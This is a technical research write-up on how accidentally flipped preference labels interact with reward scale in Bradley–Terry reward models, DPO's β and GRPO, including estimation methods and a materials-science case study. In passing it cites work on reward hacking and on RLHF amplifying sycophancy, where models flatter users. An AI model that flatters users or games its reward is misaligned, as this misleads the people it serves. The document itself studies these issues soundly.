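If accidental flips shrank every reward gap by the same factor, developers could largely ignore them, because the unit of reward is arbitrary. A constant flip rate shrinks small gaps by nearly the same factor, but not wide ones. The factor is exactly the same for all gaps if the flip rate falls in one particular way as the gap widens.

### Constant flips and the log-odds of a label

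Qu and colleagues show that, for a single pair, the plain DPO loss is lowest when the gap is log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the share of labels that favor the first response after any flips. Flips therefore change the fitted gap by the same amount as they change the log-odds of the labels. We derive the algebra below from the flip formula, writing κ for 1 − 2ε, so a flip rate of 0.1 gives κ = 0.8.

1. Without flips, the first response gets a share σ(Δ) of the labels, and 2σ(Δ) − 1 = tanh(Δ/2). The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.
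2. Flips shrink this lead by the factor κ, so 2q − 1 = κ tanh(Δ/2).
3. For any probability q, the log-odds equal 2 artanh(2q − 1), where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Therefore

log(q/(1 − q)) = 2 artanh(κ tanh(Δ/2)).

For small gaps, this expands to

κΔ − κ(1 − κ²)Δ³/12 + …

The first term only rescales the gap by κ. The second term is about ε(1 − ε)Δ²/3 times the first, which is 3% when ε is 0.1 and the gap is 1. For very large gaps, the log-odds level off at log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 when ε is 0.1.

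| Reward gap | Log-odds with 10% flips | Gap multiplied by 0.8 | Correct labels with 10% flips | Correct labels if rewards are multiplied by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.397 | 0.4 | 59.8% | 59.9% |
| 1 | 0.776 | 0.8 | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.6 | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| 3 | 1.83 | 2.4 | 86.2% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 2.14 | 4.0 | 89.5% | 98.2% |

Whether the difference matters depends on the spread of the gaps in a dataset. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, about 95% of them are below 2 in size, and flipping 10% of the labels affects those pairs almost like a change of scale. With a standard deviation of 4, nearly half the gaps exceed 3 in size, where the log-odds are lower than the rescaled value by about a quarter or more.

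*ROPO* (2024) proves that flipping labels at a constant rate ε shifts the preference probability DPO learns by 2ε|p − ½|, where p is the probability without flips, and concludes that DPO is not noise-tolerant. The theorem is correct, but much of the shift can be harmless because it only changes the reward scale, which developers can undo by tuning. At a reward gap of 1, for example, 10% flips lower the probability from 73.1% to 68.5%. Multiplying the rewards by 0.8 instead would produce most of that drop, to 69.0%.

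A constant flip rate can also rescale the average update exactly if the training method doesn't use log-odds. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) studies reinforcement learning from labels that record only which of two outcomes was better. In its method, flips at a constant rate ε multiply the average update by 1 − 2ε. The variance of each label doesn't shrink with the average, so flips weaken the signal relative to the noise.

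### The flip rate that duplicates reward scale

To find a flip rate that rescales Bradley–Terry rewards exactly, set the log-odds equal to cΔ for some c between 0 and 1 and solve for ε. The result is

ε(Δ) = ½[1 − tanh(cΔ/2)/tanh(Δ/2)].

At a tie, where the formula divides zero by zero, the limit is (1 − c)/2. The table uses c = 0.5, which simplifies the formula to σ(Δ/2)σ(−Δ/2).

| Reward gap | Flip rate | Correct labels before flips | Correct labels after flips |
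|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 23.5% | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| 2 | 19.7% | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| 4 | 10.5% | 98.2% | 88.1% |
| 6 | 4.5% | 99.8% | 95.3% |

After the flips, pairs with a gap of 2 are labeled correctly as often as pairs with a gap of 1 were before, and pairs with a gap of 4 as often as pairs with a gap of 2 were. An annotator who makes these flips has the same probability of giving each label as one who never flips but has twice the noise scale, so we can't tell the two apart from their labels, however many we collect.

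A flip rate that fades in this way adds nothing to the Bradley–Terry model, because multiplying the reward by a single factor has the same effect. No single factor can reproduce the effect of a flip rate that stays constant, grows with the gap or depends on something else, such as length.

Many flip rates that fall as the reward gap grows are only roughly equivalent to a rescaling. The earlier example, σ(−1 − |Δ|), shrinks the log-odds by 26% at a gap of 1 but by only 8% at a gap of 4. A flip rate that falls more slowly, σ(−0.9 − 0.3|Δ|), keeps the share of correct labels within about 1.1 percentage points of what halving the rewards would give, for all gaps up to 4. The reward-gap feature in flipping-aware DPO allows curves of this kind, so training has a second way to adjust the reward scale.

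Even an exact rescaling makes learning harder. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tests its method on a small simulated environment at different label temperatures. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.1 did not affect performance, but doubling it made performance worse. Doubling the temperature halves the reward scale, as the flips in the table do. Near a tie, annotators must then supply about four times as many labels to show which response is better.

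This handicap should disappear with enough labels. Aouad and colleagues prove a theorem that predicts the same growth in performance for labels with Bradley–Terry noise as for noiseless labels, but only at larger numbers of comparisons. They suggest that their fit is slightly looser on noisy labels because averaging out the noise takes extra samples.

### A separate flip rate for every pair

Reward scale and flips can't be separated if every pair can have its own flip rate. Suppose 70% of the labels on a pair favor the first response. The following explanations all fit exactly.

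| Reward gap | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0% |
| 1 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 23.7% |
| 4 | 29.3% |
| unlimited | 30% |

More labels on this pair would measure the 70% more precisely, but they would not help choose between the rows. If flip rates above one half are possible, a gap of −2 with a flip rate of 76.3% also fits.

If each pair has its own flip rate below one half, the labels show only which response is better and the smallest reward gap that could explain them. Developers could multiply every reward by 10, raise the flip rates to match and fit the labels just as well, but training on the larger rewards would produce a very different model. If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability and β is 1, the trained model chooses the first response 70% of the time with a gap of 0.85, 88% of the time with a gap of 2, and always with an unlimited gap. A method that estimates flip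 rates for individual pairs therefore needs to constrain the rates across pairs, for example by making them depend on a few features.

### Choosing the best of N responses

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the rewards, so multiplying them all by 0.8 doesn't change which response it picks.

The same holds for methods that train a language model to imitate best-of-N sampling. *BOND* (2024) shows that best-of-N sampling solves a KL-regularized problem in which the reward is the logarithm of a response's quantile (the share of the reference model's responses that it beats). *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) derives a training objective that also depends only on the ranking. Any increasing transformation of the rewards leaves both objectives unchanged.

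When reward gaps are wide, constant flips do more than rescale them, so they can change the ranking. The ranking stays the same if annotators compare every pair of responses equally often and there are plenty of labels. It then follows total wins, and constant flips multiply every response's total by κ and add the same constant, which preserves the order.

Flips can change the order of the fitted rewards when annotators compare only some of the pairs. Suppose responses A, B, C and D have rewards of 5, 4, 2 and 0, and annotators compare A with D, B with C, and C with D. With 10% flips, A's fitted advantage over D is 2.14. B's is larger, at 2.83, because it is the sum of two smaller gaps (B over C and C over D, about 1.42 each), which flips compress less. The fit therefore ranks B above A, and best-of-N picks the wrong response. Rescaling the rewards by 0.8 would keep the order, with A at 4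 and B at 3.2. Direct comparisons between A and B would help correct the mistake.

### Training with a divergence penalty

The best policy under a divergence penalty is proportional to π_ref e^(r/β), so multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. If c is below 1, the trained model stays closer to the reference model.

In the earlier example of two responses with a reward gap of 2, the best policy at β = 1 chose the better response 88% of the time. If training on near-tie flips multiplies the reward model's gaps by 0.8, that share falls to 83%. Lowering β to 0.8 restores it to 88%. A developer who adjusts β to meet a fixed divergence budget, as Kallus proposes, makes this correction without knowing the flip rate.

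The correction restores unwanted behavior as well as wanted behavior. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that when training changes the model only slightly, the change in how often it flatters users is roughly proportional to the covariance between flattery and reward. Halving all the rewards halves that covariance, so a model trained on noisier labels may flatter users less just because training changed it less.

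The equivalence between rewards and β describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* notes that reinforcement learning algorithms are notoriously sensitive to the scale of rewards. If rewards and β both fall by 20%, the objective and its gradients also shrink by 20%. With plain gradient descent, developers would have to raise the learning rate by 25% to keep the same pace.

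Some algorithms already remove the scale of the rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division, which Dr. GRPO omits, as the important difference between variants. The paper analyzes rewards from a verifier, but the same division applies to the output of a reward model. A common factor of 0.8 remains in Dr. GRPO but cancels in GRPO, where it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so a developer using GRPO shouldn't lower β to compensate for it.

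Scale also matters when developers add another term to the learned reward, such as a penalty of fixed size for long responses. If flips shrink the learned reward, the penalty becomes relatively stronger. Changing β can't fix this, because it rescales both terms equally.

### The two roles of β in DPO

In DPO, developers have to correct for reward scale through β. As in the previous section, let t be the difference between two responses in log(π/π_ref). DPO fits σ(βt) to the labels. With clean labels, the best t is Δ/β, and flips on nearly tied pairs reduce it to κΔ/β. Multiplying β by κ restores the policy that clean labels would give. A developer who would use β = 0.1 on clean labels should therefore use about 0.08 when 10% of labels are flipped, provided most gaps are small.

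Kruzhilov (2026) gives the general version of this argument in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. The β in the DPO loss equals λ/s, where λ is the coefficient of the divergence penalty and s is the annotators' noise scale. The labels can't determine λ and s separately. In these terms, a constant flip rate raises s from 1 to 1/κ near a tie.

The loss doesn't show which β is right, because it depends only on the product βt. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback twice, once with β = 0.01 and once with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. The validation losses were nearly identical, but the divergences from the reference model differed by a factor of about 3. The win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, differed by about 14 percentage points. Developers who tune β to correct for flips therefore need to measure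 divergence or response quality.

Changing β also changes how fast DPO learns. The gradient of the loss with respect to t has size βσ(−βt), which is β/2 at the start of training. If β is very small, the gradient is too weak to move the model far from the reference, even though a small β should allow more movement. In one sweep using plain stochastic gradient descent, Kruzhilov found the largest final divergence, 0.83 per token, at β = 0.002. At β = 0.01 the divergence was 0.54, and at the smallest values the model barely moved.

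He explains this by assuming that learning effectively stops once the gradient falls below a threshold τ. Setting βσ(−βt) equal to τ gives

t = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1).

Below β = 2τ, training never starts, and t is largest when β is about 4.6τ. He estimates τ at about 0.0006 for these runs. By this formula, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.08 increases t by about 20%, close to the 25% needed to undo 10% flips near a tie. But the same proportional cut from 0.0025 to 0.002 reduces t by about 8%. At such small values, the standard correction moves the policy the wrong way unless the developer also raises the learning rate.

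Kruzhilov divides the loss by β, which keeps the same optimum but stops β from changing the size of the initial gradient. He doesn't claim that this beats a well-tuned DPO run, and eight paired runs showed no statistically significant difference after he matched the learning rates. The AdamW optimizer partly hides the problem by adjusting its own step sizes.

Large changes in β can greatly affect quality. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) varies β in an online version of DPO and reports quality on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. The peak rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002. β differs 50-fold between those settings, whereas correcting for 10% flips near ties only requires dividing it by 1.25. If most gaps in a dataset are small, choosing a good β may matter more than correcting it for a modest flip rate.

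### Evidence from flipped labels

The experiments on β vary the scale but not the flip rate, so they don't test the correction directly. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) provides a better clue. It flips labels on a dataset of planning tasks and compares trained models with PaLM 2-L, a Google language model.

| Flip rate | κ | DPO win rate | GDPO win rate |
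|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 81.5% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 79.6% | 81.1% |

Between the first row and the last, near-tie gaps shrink by half, but plain DPO loses only 3.5 points. This is consistent with flips mostly changing the scale of the rewards, though the distinctions may also be easy enough to learn despite a lot of noise.

GDPO, the paper's proposed method, multiplies βt by 2p̂ − 1, where the soft label p̂ is the estimated probability that the chosen response is better. If p̂ were 1 − ε for every pair, GDPO would be plain DPO with β multiplied by κ, which is the near-tie correction. But p̂ varies from pair to pair, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of rescaling.

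*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* finds that the best β falls as noise increases. This result provides little evidence about flipped labels, because the noise came from low-quality text in the supervised training before DPO and the preference pairs stayed the same. The paper also gives a formula in which the best β is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards, so multiplying the rewards by 0.8 multiplies the best β by 0.8.

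Retuning β in the comparison by Qu and colleagues would test this directly. The near-tie correction would lower plain DPO's β from 0.1 to 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 with 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped, and the learning rate would be tuned separately for each. If this removed most of rDPO's advantage over plain DPO, that advantage would be mainly a matter of scale. Any remaining advantage would more likely come from pairs with wide reward gaps, where flips do more than rescale the reward.

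### Groups of pairs with different flip rates

Developers can correct for a scale factor by tuning β only if the factor is the same for all prompts. Suppose labels have a flip rate of 5% on prompts that call for short responses and 25% on prompts that call for long ones. Near a tie, the fitted reward gaps are 0.9 and 0.5 times the true gaps, so the same difference in quality produces a gap 1.8 times as large on the short-response prompts. This ratio rises toward about 2.7 as the true gap grows.

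The table shows what this does to a policy when every pair has a true gap of 1 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability. With clean labels and β = 1, the policy would choose the better response 73.1% of the time in both groups.

| β | Better response chosen, short | Better response chosen, long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.8% | 61.6% |
| 0.89 | 73.1% | 63.0% |
| 0.47 | 86.8% | 73.1% |

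No single β gives the right policy for both groups. Using the average flip rate of 15% doesn't help, because dividing every near-tie gap by 0.7 leaves the ratio between the groups at 1.8.

Differences in ordinary choice noise create the same problem. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each prompt its own noise scale, which divides all the reward gaps for that prompt. The labels determine only the ratio of the reward gap to the noise scale. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) models the noise scale as a function of the annotator's background, to represent differences in expertise. If specialists label the medical prompts and less careful annotators label everything else, a reward model will learn larger gaps for medical responses even if the differences in quality are the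 same.

When the scale varies only between prompts, the ranking of responses to each prompt is still correct, so best-of-N is unaffected. GRPO also cancels these differences in scale, because it divides by a separate standard deviation for each prompt. But this division also discards real differences in how much response quality varies from prompt to prompt.

Flip rates that vary between responses to the same prompt are more harmful, because they can change the ranking. Suppose A is a long response with a reward of 1.2, and B and C are short ones with rewards of 1 and 0. The flip rate is 25% for pairs that include A and 5% for B against C. Annotators prefer A to B 52.5% of the time, A to C 63.4% of the time and B to C 70.8% of the time. Most labels in each pair favor the response with the higher reward, but with 100 labels per pair, A averages 115.9 wins and B averages 118.3, so the Bradley–Terry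 fit ranks B first.

The mistake is small here, since B is only 0.2 worse than A. For close pairs with these flip rates, the order reverses only if A's advantage over B is less than about a quarter of B's advantage over C. The fit also depends on which pairs annotators compare, as Xing shows for near ties. If they compared only A with B and B with C, the fit would match the majority preference on both pairs and rank A first.

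Flips that favor one kind of response add a bias toward it rather than rescaling the reward gap. In the earlier example, the annotator picks the longer response without reading in 30% of comparisons. When the two responses are equally good, the longer one gets 65% of the labels, which gives it a fitted advantage of 0.62. It gets most of the labels unless its true reward is more than 0.92 below the other's. Multiplying the rewards by a constant can't remove this advantage, and best-of-N will select longer responses over slightly better short ones.

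For flips that don't favor either response, a developer can use a different scale for each group of pairs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a similar method, which multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a rationality parameter and lowers it for comparisons where cognitive biases are likely. In the example with short and long responses, parameter values of 0.9 and 0.5 would turn a true gap of 1 into fitted gaps of 0.98 and 0.94. The correction is weaker at wide gaps, where a true gap of 3 becomes fitted gaps of 2.5 and 2.0.

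Lowering the rationality parameter reduces a label's influence on weights that many pairs share, but it can enlarge an error when a pair has enough labels to determine its own reward gap. If bias leads 60% of annotators to choose the worse response, plain Bradley–Terry gives that response an advantage of 0.41. With a rationality parameter of 0.5, the advantage doubles to 0.81. The method therefore works better for pairs where annotators are inconsistent than for pairs where most of them are wrong.

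To apply any of these corrections, we must know how much each group's gaps have shrunk. Annotators may split more evenly on long responses because they make more slips, or because the long responses in the dataset really are closer in quality. A correction should widen the gaps only in the first case.

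## Separating the flip rate from reward scale with one label per pair

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, and a single label can't show whether the annotator made a mistake. Developers who want to correct for flips therefore have to estimate the flip rate from patterns across pairs. This is possible in principle because the reward gap between responses A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Without added flips, the log-odds of the labels add up in the same way, and a constant flip rate disturbs this. The accuracy of the estimate depends mostly on how many pairs have wide gaps.

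### Three responses with known probabilities

Suppose first that annotators have compared three responses, A, B and C, so often that we know the exact share of labels for each pair. Flipping labels at a constant rate ε shrinks the largest log-odds most, so the log-odds of A over B and of B over C no longer add up to those of A over C. The size of the discrepancy determines ε.

Let q be the share of labels for the better response in a pair, and let m = 2q − 1 be its lead. As before, κ = 1 − 2ε and m = κ tanh(Δ/2).

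1. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, and tanh(x + y) = (tanh x + tanh y)/(1 + tanh x tanh y).
2. Replacing each tanh by m/κ gives m_ac = (m_ab + m_bc)/(1 + m_ab·m_bc/κ²).
3. Solving for κ² gives

κ² = m_ab·m_bc·m_ac / (m_ab + m_bc − m_ac).

Suppose ε = 0.1 and the reward gaps are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 4 for A over C. The better response then gets 80.5%, 80.5% and 88.6% of the labels. The leads are 0.609, 0.609 and 0.771, so κ² is 0.2863/0.4473, or 0.64. This gives κ = 0.8 and recovers ε = 0.1. Plain Bradley–Terry, fitted to the first two shares, would predict 94.4% for A over C instead of 88.6%.

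Any share between 80.5% and 94.4% on the widest pair would have fitted some constant flip rate, from 19.5% at the lower end to zero at the upper end. Three responses give three shares and three unknowns (two gaps and ε), which is enough to calculate ε but not to check the model. Four responses give six shares and only four unknowns, so they can check it. If the flip rate is constant, all four triples must give the same ε.

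The formula detects flips only if they make the log-odds non-additive. Flips that have exactly the same effect as a change of reward scale leave the log-odds additive, so the formula gives ε = 0 for them.

### How many labels the calculation needs

In practice, we can only estimate the shares. The table compares the true share on the widest pair with the share that plain Bradley–Terry would predict from the two shorter pairs, again with ε = 0.1. The last column gives the number of labels on the widest pair at which this difference equals one standard error, assuming the shares on the shorter pairs are known.

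| Gaps | Labels for the better response, widest pair | Bradley–Terry prediction | Labels for one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 and 1 | 68.5% | 68.9% | about 15,000 |
| 1, 1 and 2 | 80.5% | 82.5% | about 370 |
| 2, 2 and 4 | 88.6% | 94.4% | about 30 |
| 3, 3 and 6 | 89.8% | 97.5% | about 15 |

A difference of two standard errors, a more usual standard of evidence, takes four times as many labels. The shorter pairs also need labels. If all three pairs get the same number, a difference of one standard error takes about 40 labels per pair in the third row and about 40,000 in the first.

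The number of labels needed rises steeply as the gaps shrink because, for small gaps, the discrepancy in the log-odds is proportional to the cube of the gaps. Halving every gap cuts the discrepancy to about an eighth, so detecting it takes about 64 times as many labels. With gaps of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the last column would be about 820,000.

Small errors in the shares also affect the estimate of ε much more in the first row than in the third. In the third row, raising or lowering the share on the widest pair by one percentage point moves the estimate to 0.085 or 0.114. In the first row, lowering the share by one point moves the estimate from 0.10 to 0.22. Raising it by one point puts it above the Bradley–Terry prediction, so only a negative flip rate would fit.

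### A shared reward function in place of repeated labels

A reward model can pool labels from different pairs. Suppose the responses are solutions to mathematics problems, and the reward is a weight w times the number of correct steps. Each pair has only one label, but all pairs in which one solution has exactly one more correct step have the same reward gap, w, so their labels act like repeated labels of a single pair.

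If the reward scale w is 2 and the flip rate ε is 0.1, the better solution gets 80.5% of the labels when it is one step ahead and 88.6% when it is two steps ahead. These two shares determine both w and ε. About 600 labels at each difference give an estimate of ε with a standard error of 2 percentage points. If w is 0.5, the same precision takes about 800,000 labels at each difference.

The reward could be any function of the number of correct steps, not just a proportional one, because the reward gap between zero and two correct steps must still equal the gap from zero to one plus the gap from one to two. The separation depends on many pairs sharing the same few gaps.

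At the other extreme, every response has its own unrestricted reward and appears in only one comparison. The reward gaps then don't constrain one another, so the labels can't separate the flip rate ε from the rewards, even if we know the exact label shares for every pair. If the less-preferred response gets 30%, 20% and 12% of the labels on three such pairs, any constant flip rate below 12% fits all three, with wider reward gaps at higher flip rates.

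With one label per pair, the model can widen each reward gap without limit in the direction of its label, which pushes the probability of every recorded label toward 1 − ε. The best fit is then a flip rate of ε = 0, however many labels annotators flipped.

Neural reward models fall between these extremes. They can memorize individual labels, but they also learn patterns that carry over to new pairs, so developers can fit the reward on some pairs and estimate ε on others.

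The flip rate is harder to separate from reward scale if it varies with length, because smaller reward gaps between long responses can look like more frequent flips. If all three pairs in a triple of long responses have the same flip rate, we can still use the formula for κ² to distinguish the two. If each pair has its own flip rate, the three observed shares are too few to determine the five unknowns, which are three flip rates and two independent reward gaps.

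### Identification through the shape of the curve

Economists have studied the same problem in surveys, where an interviewer may tick the wrong box. Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, model the probability of observing a 1 as

α₀ + (1 − α₀ − α₁)F(x),

where α₀ is the chance that a true 0 appears as a 1, α₁ is the chance of the opposite mistake, and F is a known curve such as the logistic. Setting both error rates to ε and F(x) to σ(Δ) gives the formula for constant flips. Their condition α₀ + α₁ < 1 then becomes ε < ½.

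Hug (2010), in *The Effect of Misclassifications in Probit Models*, points out that we can estimate these error rates only because we assume the form of the curve. The same is true of the contaminated logistic curve in Copas (1988). Flips multiply the slope of the choice curve by κ at every gap. A smaller reward scale also flattens the curve near a tie, but steepens it at wide gaps because the curve takes longer to level off. At a gap of 5, the slope is about 0.005 with 10% flips and 0.014 with rewards multiplied by 0.8 instead. We can use this difference to estimate ε only if we know what the slope would have been without flips.

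Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, acknowledges that the method needs a strong assumption about the distribution of the noise. How much this matters depends on which other distributions are plausible. Suppose annotators follow Thurstone's normal curve and flip 5% of their labels. For gaps of 2, 2 and 4, the formula for κ² gives a flip rate of 4.5%, close enough for most purposes. But if the choice noise follows a Cauchy distribution, which has many more extreme values, the formula gives 7% even though nobody flips labels. If the curve is entirely unknown, as in Kallus's method, a plateau at 90% is treated as part of the curve.

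Even with the right curve, the correction can do more harm than good in small samples. But when Hausman and colleagues simulated samples of 5,000 observations and reversed 2%, 5% or 20% of the outcomes, their estimator came much closer to the true coefficients than plain probit, the standard regression based on the normal curve. Hausman reports that reversing as few as 2% of outcomes could bias the probit estimates significantly.

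Hug repeated the simulations with 1,000 to 5,000 observations. When the two error rates were equal and he estimated them as one number, the correction generally helped only if the rate was at least 5%, and the benefit depended on the sample size and the coefficient. When he estimated the two equal rates separately, plain probit had smaller errors for every coefficient at every sample size. The calculations often failed to converge, and his results include only the runs that did, so they may overstate how well the correction works.

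The design of these simulations may explain some of the difficulty. Most true probabilities lie between about 6% and 68%, by a rough calculation from the equation that generates the data, so few observations come from the upper part of the curve, where flips are easiest to see. Preference datasets are often much larger than 5,000 labels, but a dataset made up of close pairs also has few observations where flips are easy to see.

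Meyer and Mittag (2014), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, checked estimators of this kind against the truth by linking survey answers about food stamps, a US welfare program, to administrative records of who had received them. Estimators that assumed the same error rates for everyone were sensitive to the assumed curve. When error rates varied with people's characteristics, these estimators made the bias worse in every case Meyer and Mittag examined.

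The same problem can arise in a reward model if developers assume a constant flip rate ε when annotators make more errors on long responses. Estimators that let the errors depend on people's characteristics worked well only with an accurate model of misreporting or with validation data.

### Reading the flip rate from the most one-sided pairs

Another approach avoids the logistic assumption by looking only at the most lopsided pairs. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) describe it for classification in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. If some cases are so clear that their correct label is certain, any disagreement in their observed labels must come from flips. For comparisons with a constant flip rate, ε therefore equals 1 minus the highest share of labels that any response gets against another.

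The method assumes that the dataset contains pairs with very wide reward gaps. Without them, it counts ordinary choice noise as flips. With a true ε of 0.1 and a widest gap of 4, the highest share of labels favoring the higher-reward response is 88.6%, which gives an estimate of 11.4%. If the widest gap is 2, the estimate is 19.5%. Choice noise can only add to the errors, so the estimate is best read as an upper limit on ε.

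That limit holds for true shares, but estimated shares can make ε look too low. Suppose a developer sorts pairs with very wide gaps into 100 groups of 100 labels, and the true share of correct labels in each group is 90%. By chance, the highest estimated share will be about 97%, so ε will seem to be about 3%. It is safer to choose the most one-sided group using some of the labels and measure its share using the rest.

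With one label per pair, a developer has to use a model to group the pairs. They can sort held-out pairs by fitted reward gap and count how often the labels agree with the model's ranking on the pairs with the widest gaps. If the true agreement is 90%, measuring it to within a standard error of 1 percentage point takes 900 held-out labels on such pairs. An overfitted network's predicted probabilities can't replace this count, because they can approach 100% whatever the flip rate.

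### An estimate from expert votes on crystals

In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) estimated reward scale and a flip rate together from human comparisons. They asked researchers in materials science and condensed-matter physics to compare the electronic structures of two crystals and choose the one with the flatter band, in which electron energy varies less with momentum. Flat bands can be a sign of unusual magnetism or superconductivity. Excluding ties, the researchers cast 3,504 votes on 2,953 pairs, and most pairs received a single vote.

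The model is Bradley–Terry with a constant flip rate ε and an explicit scale c. The probability of preferring the first crystal is ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(cΔ). Okabe and colleagues estimated the model in stages.

1. They divided the pairs into five parts and trained a neural reward model on four of them, keeping all the votes on a pair in the same part. This training also produced a flip rate, which they discarded.
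2. They froze the reward model and calculated the reward gaps for the pairs in the fifth part.
3. On these held-out pairs, they estimated c and ε together. They used a loss that gives less weight than the usual log-likelihood to very surprising labels.
4. They calculated how plausible each value of ε was, averaging over the plausible values of c.

The reward model fitted its training labels almost perfectly, so the flip rate should be estimated on held-out pairs. The model's rewards agree with the flipped labels it has memorized, which makes estimates from the training pairs too low. In one check on part of the training labels, with a less accurate measure of the gaps, the estimate was 6.8% on the training pairs and 30.4% on held-out pairs. The held-out estimate may be too high, because errors in the gaps can raise it.

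The scale c needs a constraint. If the fitted gaps predict nearly every label correctly, the likelihood can keep improving as c grows. As c goes to infinity, choice noise disappears and ε has to account for every label that contradicts the fitted reward. To prevent this, Okabe and colleagues used a prior that favors values of c near an initial guess. The labels still influence c through how errors become rarer as the gaps widen. But when the labels contain little information about c, the prior also affects the estimated flip rate.

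The estimate of ε was 5.0%, or about 175 votes in this dataset, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 9.2%. The prior for ε had a mean of 10% and put 95% of its weight between roughly 0.3% and 30%, so the votes gave strong evidence against high flip rates. They gave little evidence against a flip rate of zero, since the interval excludes zero only because the method allows only positive values.

The interval is also too narrow, because it takes the fitted reward model as given and treats all the votes as independent.

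Okabe and colleagues compare this 5% with the 21% of votes that disagreed with a numerical score for band flatness, and conclude that mistakes can't explain the disagreement, but this comparison leaves out ordinary choice noise. Their description of mistaken labels includes close calls between similar crystals, but in their model most errors on close calls come from σ(cΔ) and not from ε. Under the model, with a flip rate of 5%, 29% of labels would still be wrong when cΔ is 1. Their conclusion may well be right, but a separate set of pairs that ten experts all judged provides better evidence for it.

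### What the recovery tests show

Okabe and colleagues labeled 2,714 pairs with the numerical score, reversed a known share of the labels at random, and tested their estimator on the result. They repeated the test with a cruder measure of the gap. Their generator is a diffusion model, which builds a crystal by removing noise step by step, and the cruder measure compares the model's errors at a single step. Earlier work used such a measure in place of a quantity that is too hard to calculate exactly.

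| Labels reversed | Estimate from the reward model's gaps | Estimate from the cruder gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 21.1% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 27.8% | 38.3% |

Flip rates estimated from the reward model's gaps were accurate when up to 10% of labels were reversed, but the estimate was almost 8 percentage points too high when 20% were reversed. The 95% intervals for all three nonzero rates contained the true value.

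With the cruder gaps, the estimated flip rate was 18 to 21 percentage points too high throughout, and none of the intervals contained the true value. When no labels were reversed, the method gave 193 correct labels a probability above 95% of being flipped. With the reward model's gaps, it gave no correct label a probability above 50%. On the experts' votes, the cruder gaps would have given a flip rate of 20% instead of 5%. The labels and the estimation method were the same in both cases, so error in the gaps alone can be mistaken for a large number of flips.

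A test on a physical property of crystals, calculated from their atomic vibrations, is more reassuring. Its labels contained no flips, and a reward model trained on some of the pairs misordered 5.4% of the 6,662 held-out pairs, but the estimated flip rate was only 0.9%. Most of the reward model's mistakes therefore didn't count as flips, presumably because they were on close pairs, where a smaller reward scale could explain them.

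Neither test covers the hardest part of the problem, separating flips from choice noise, because every label followed a formula exactly before the reversals. A closer test would draw each label from a logistic curve, reverse a known share of the labels and check whether the method recovers both the reward scale and the flip rate ε. Repeating it with narrower reward gaps would show when the estimate starts to depend mainly on the prior.

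Estimating the flip rate is also easier than finding the flipped labels. In the tests with 5%, 10% and 20% of labels reversed, Okabe and colleagues selected the labels most likely to be flips, up to the number implied by the estimated rate. These labels were 6.6, 3.4 and 1.9 times as likely to be reversed as labels chosen at random, which means only 33% to 38% of them were flipped. Deleting them all would remove about two correct labels for every wrong one.

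### Other causes of an apparent error floor

When a developer finds that 5% of labels contradict even the widest fitted gaps, accidental flips are only one possible cause.

A poorly fitted reward model produces the same pattern if it is confidently wrong about some pairs. Suppose it reverses the true order on a share e of pairs with wide gaps, and annotators independently flip a share ε of the labels. A label then contradicts the fitted gap if exactly one of these errors occurs, so the apparent flip rate is

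e + ε − 2eε.

If annotators flip 5% of labels and the reward model independently misorders 5% of pairs, the apparent flip rate is 9.5%. Collecting more pairs with one label each would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't show how much of it comes from the annotators. Training a better reward model may help, because if the apparent rate keeps falling as the model improves, some of it probably came from the model's errors.

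Differences between annotators can also look like flips. Suppose half the annotators respond to twice the reward gap and the other half to 0.4 times the gap, and nobody clicks the wrong button. The second half makes many errors at moderate gaps, which raises the pooled error rate above that of a single logistic curve. The table shows the flip rate that the formula for κ² would give for this pool of annotators and for several others.

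| Source of the labels | Apparent flip rate, gaps 2, 2 and 4 | Apparent flip rate, gaps 6, 6 and 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry with 5% flips | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Half the annotators sensitive, half insensitive, no flips | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| Cauchy choice noise, no flips | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| 5% of annotators with opposite preferences, no flips | 5.0% | 5.0% |

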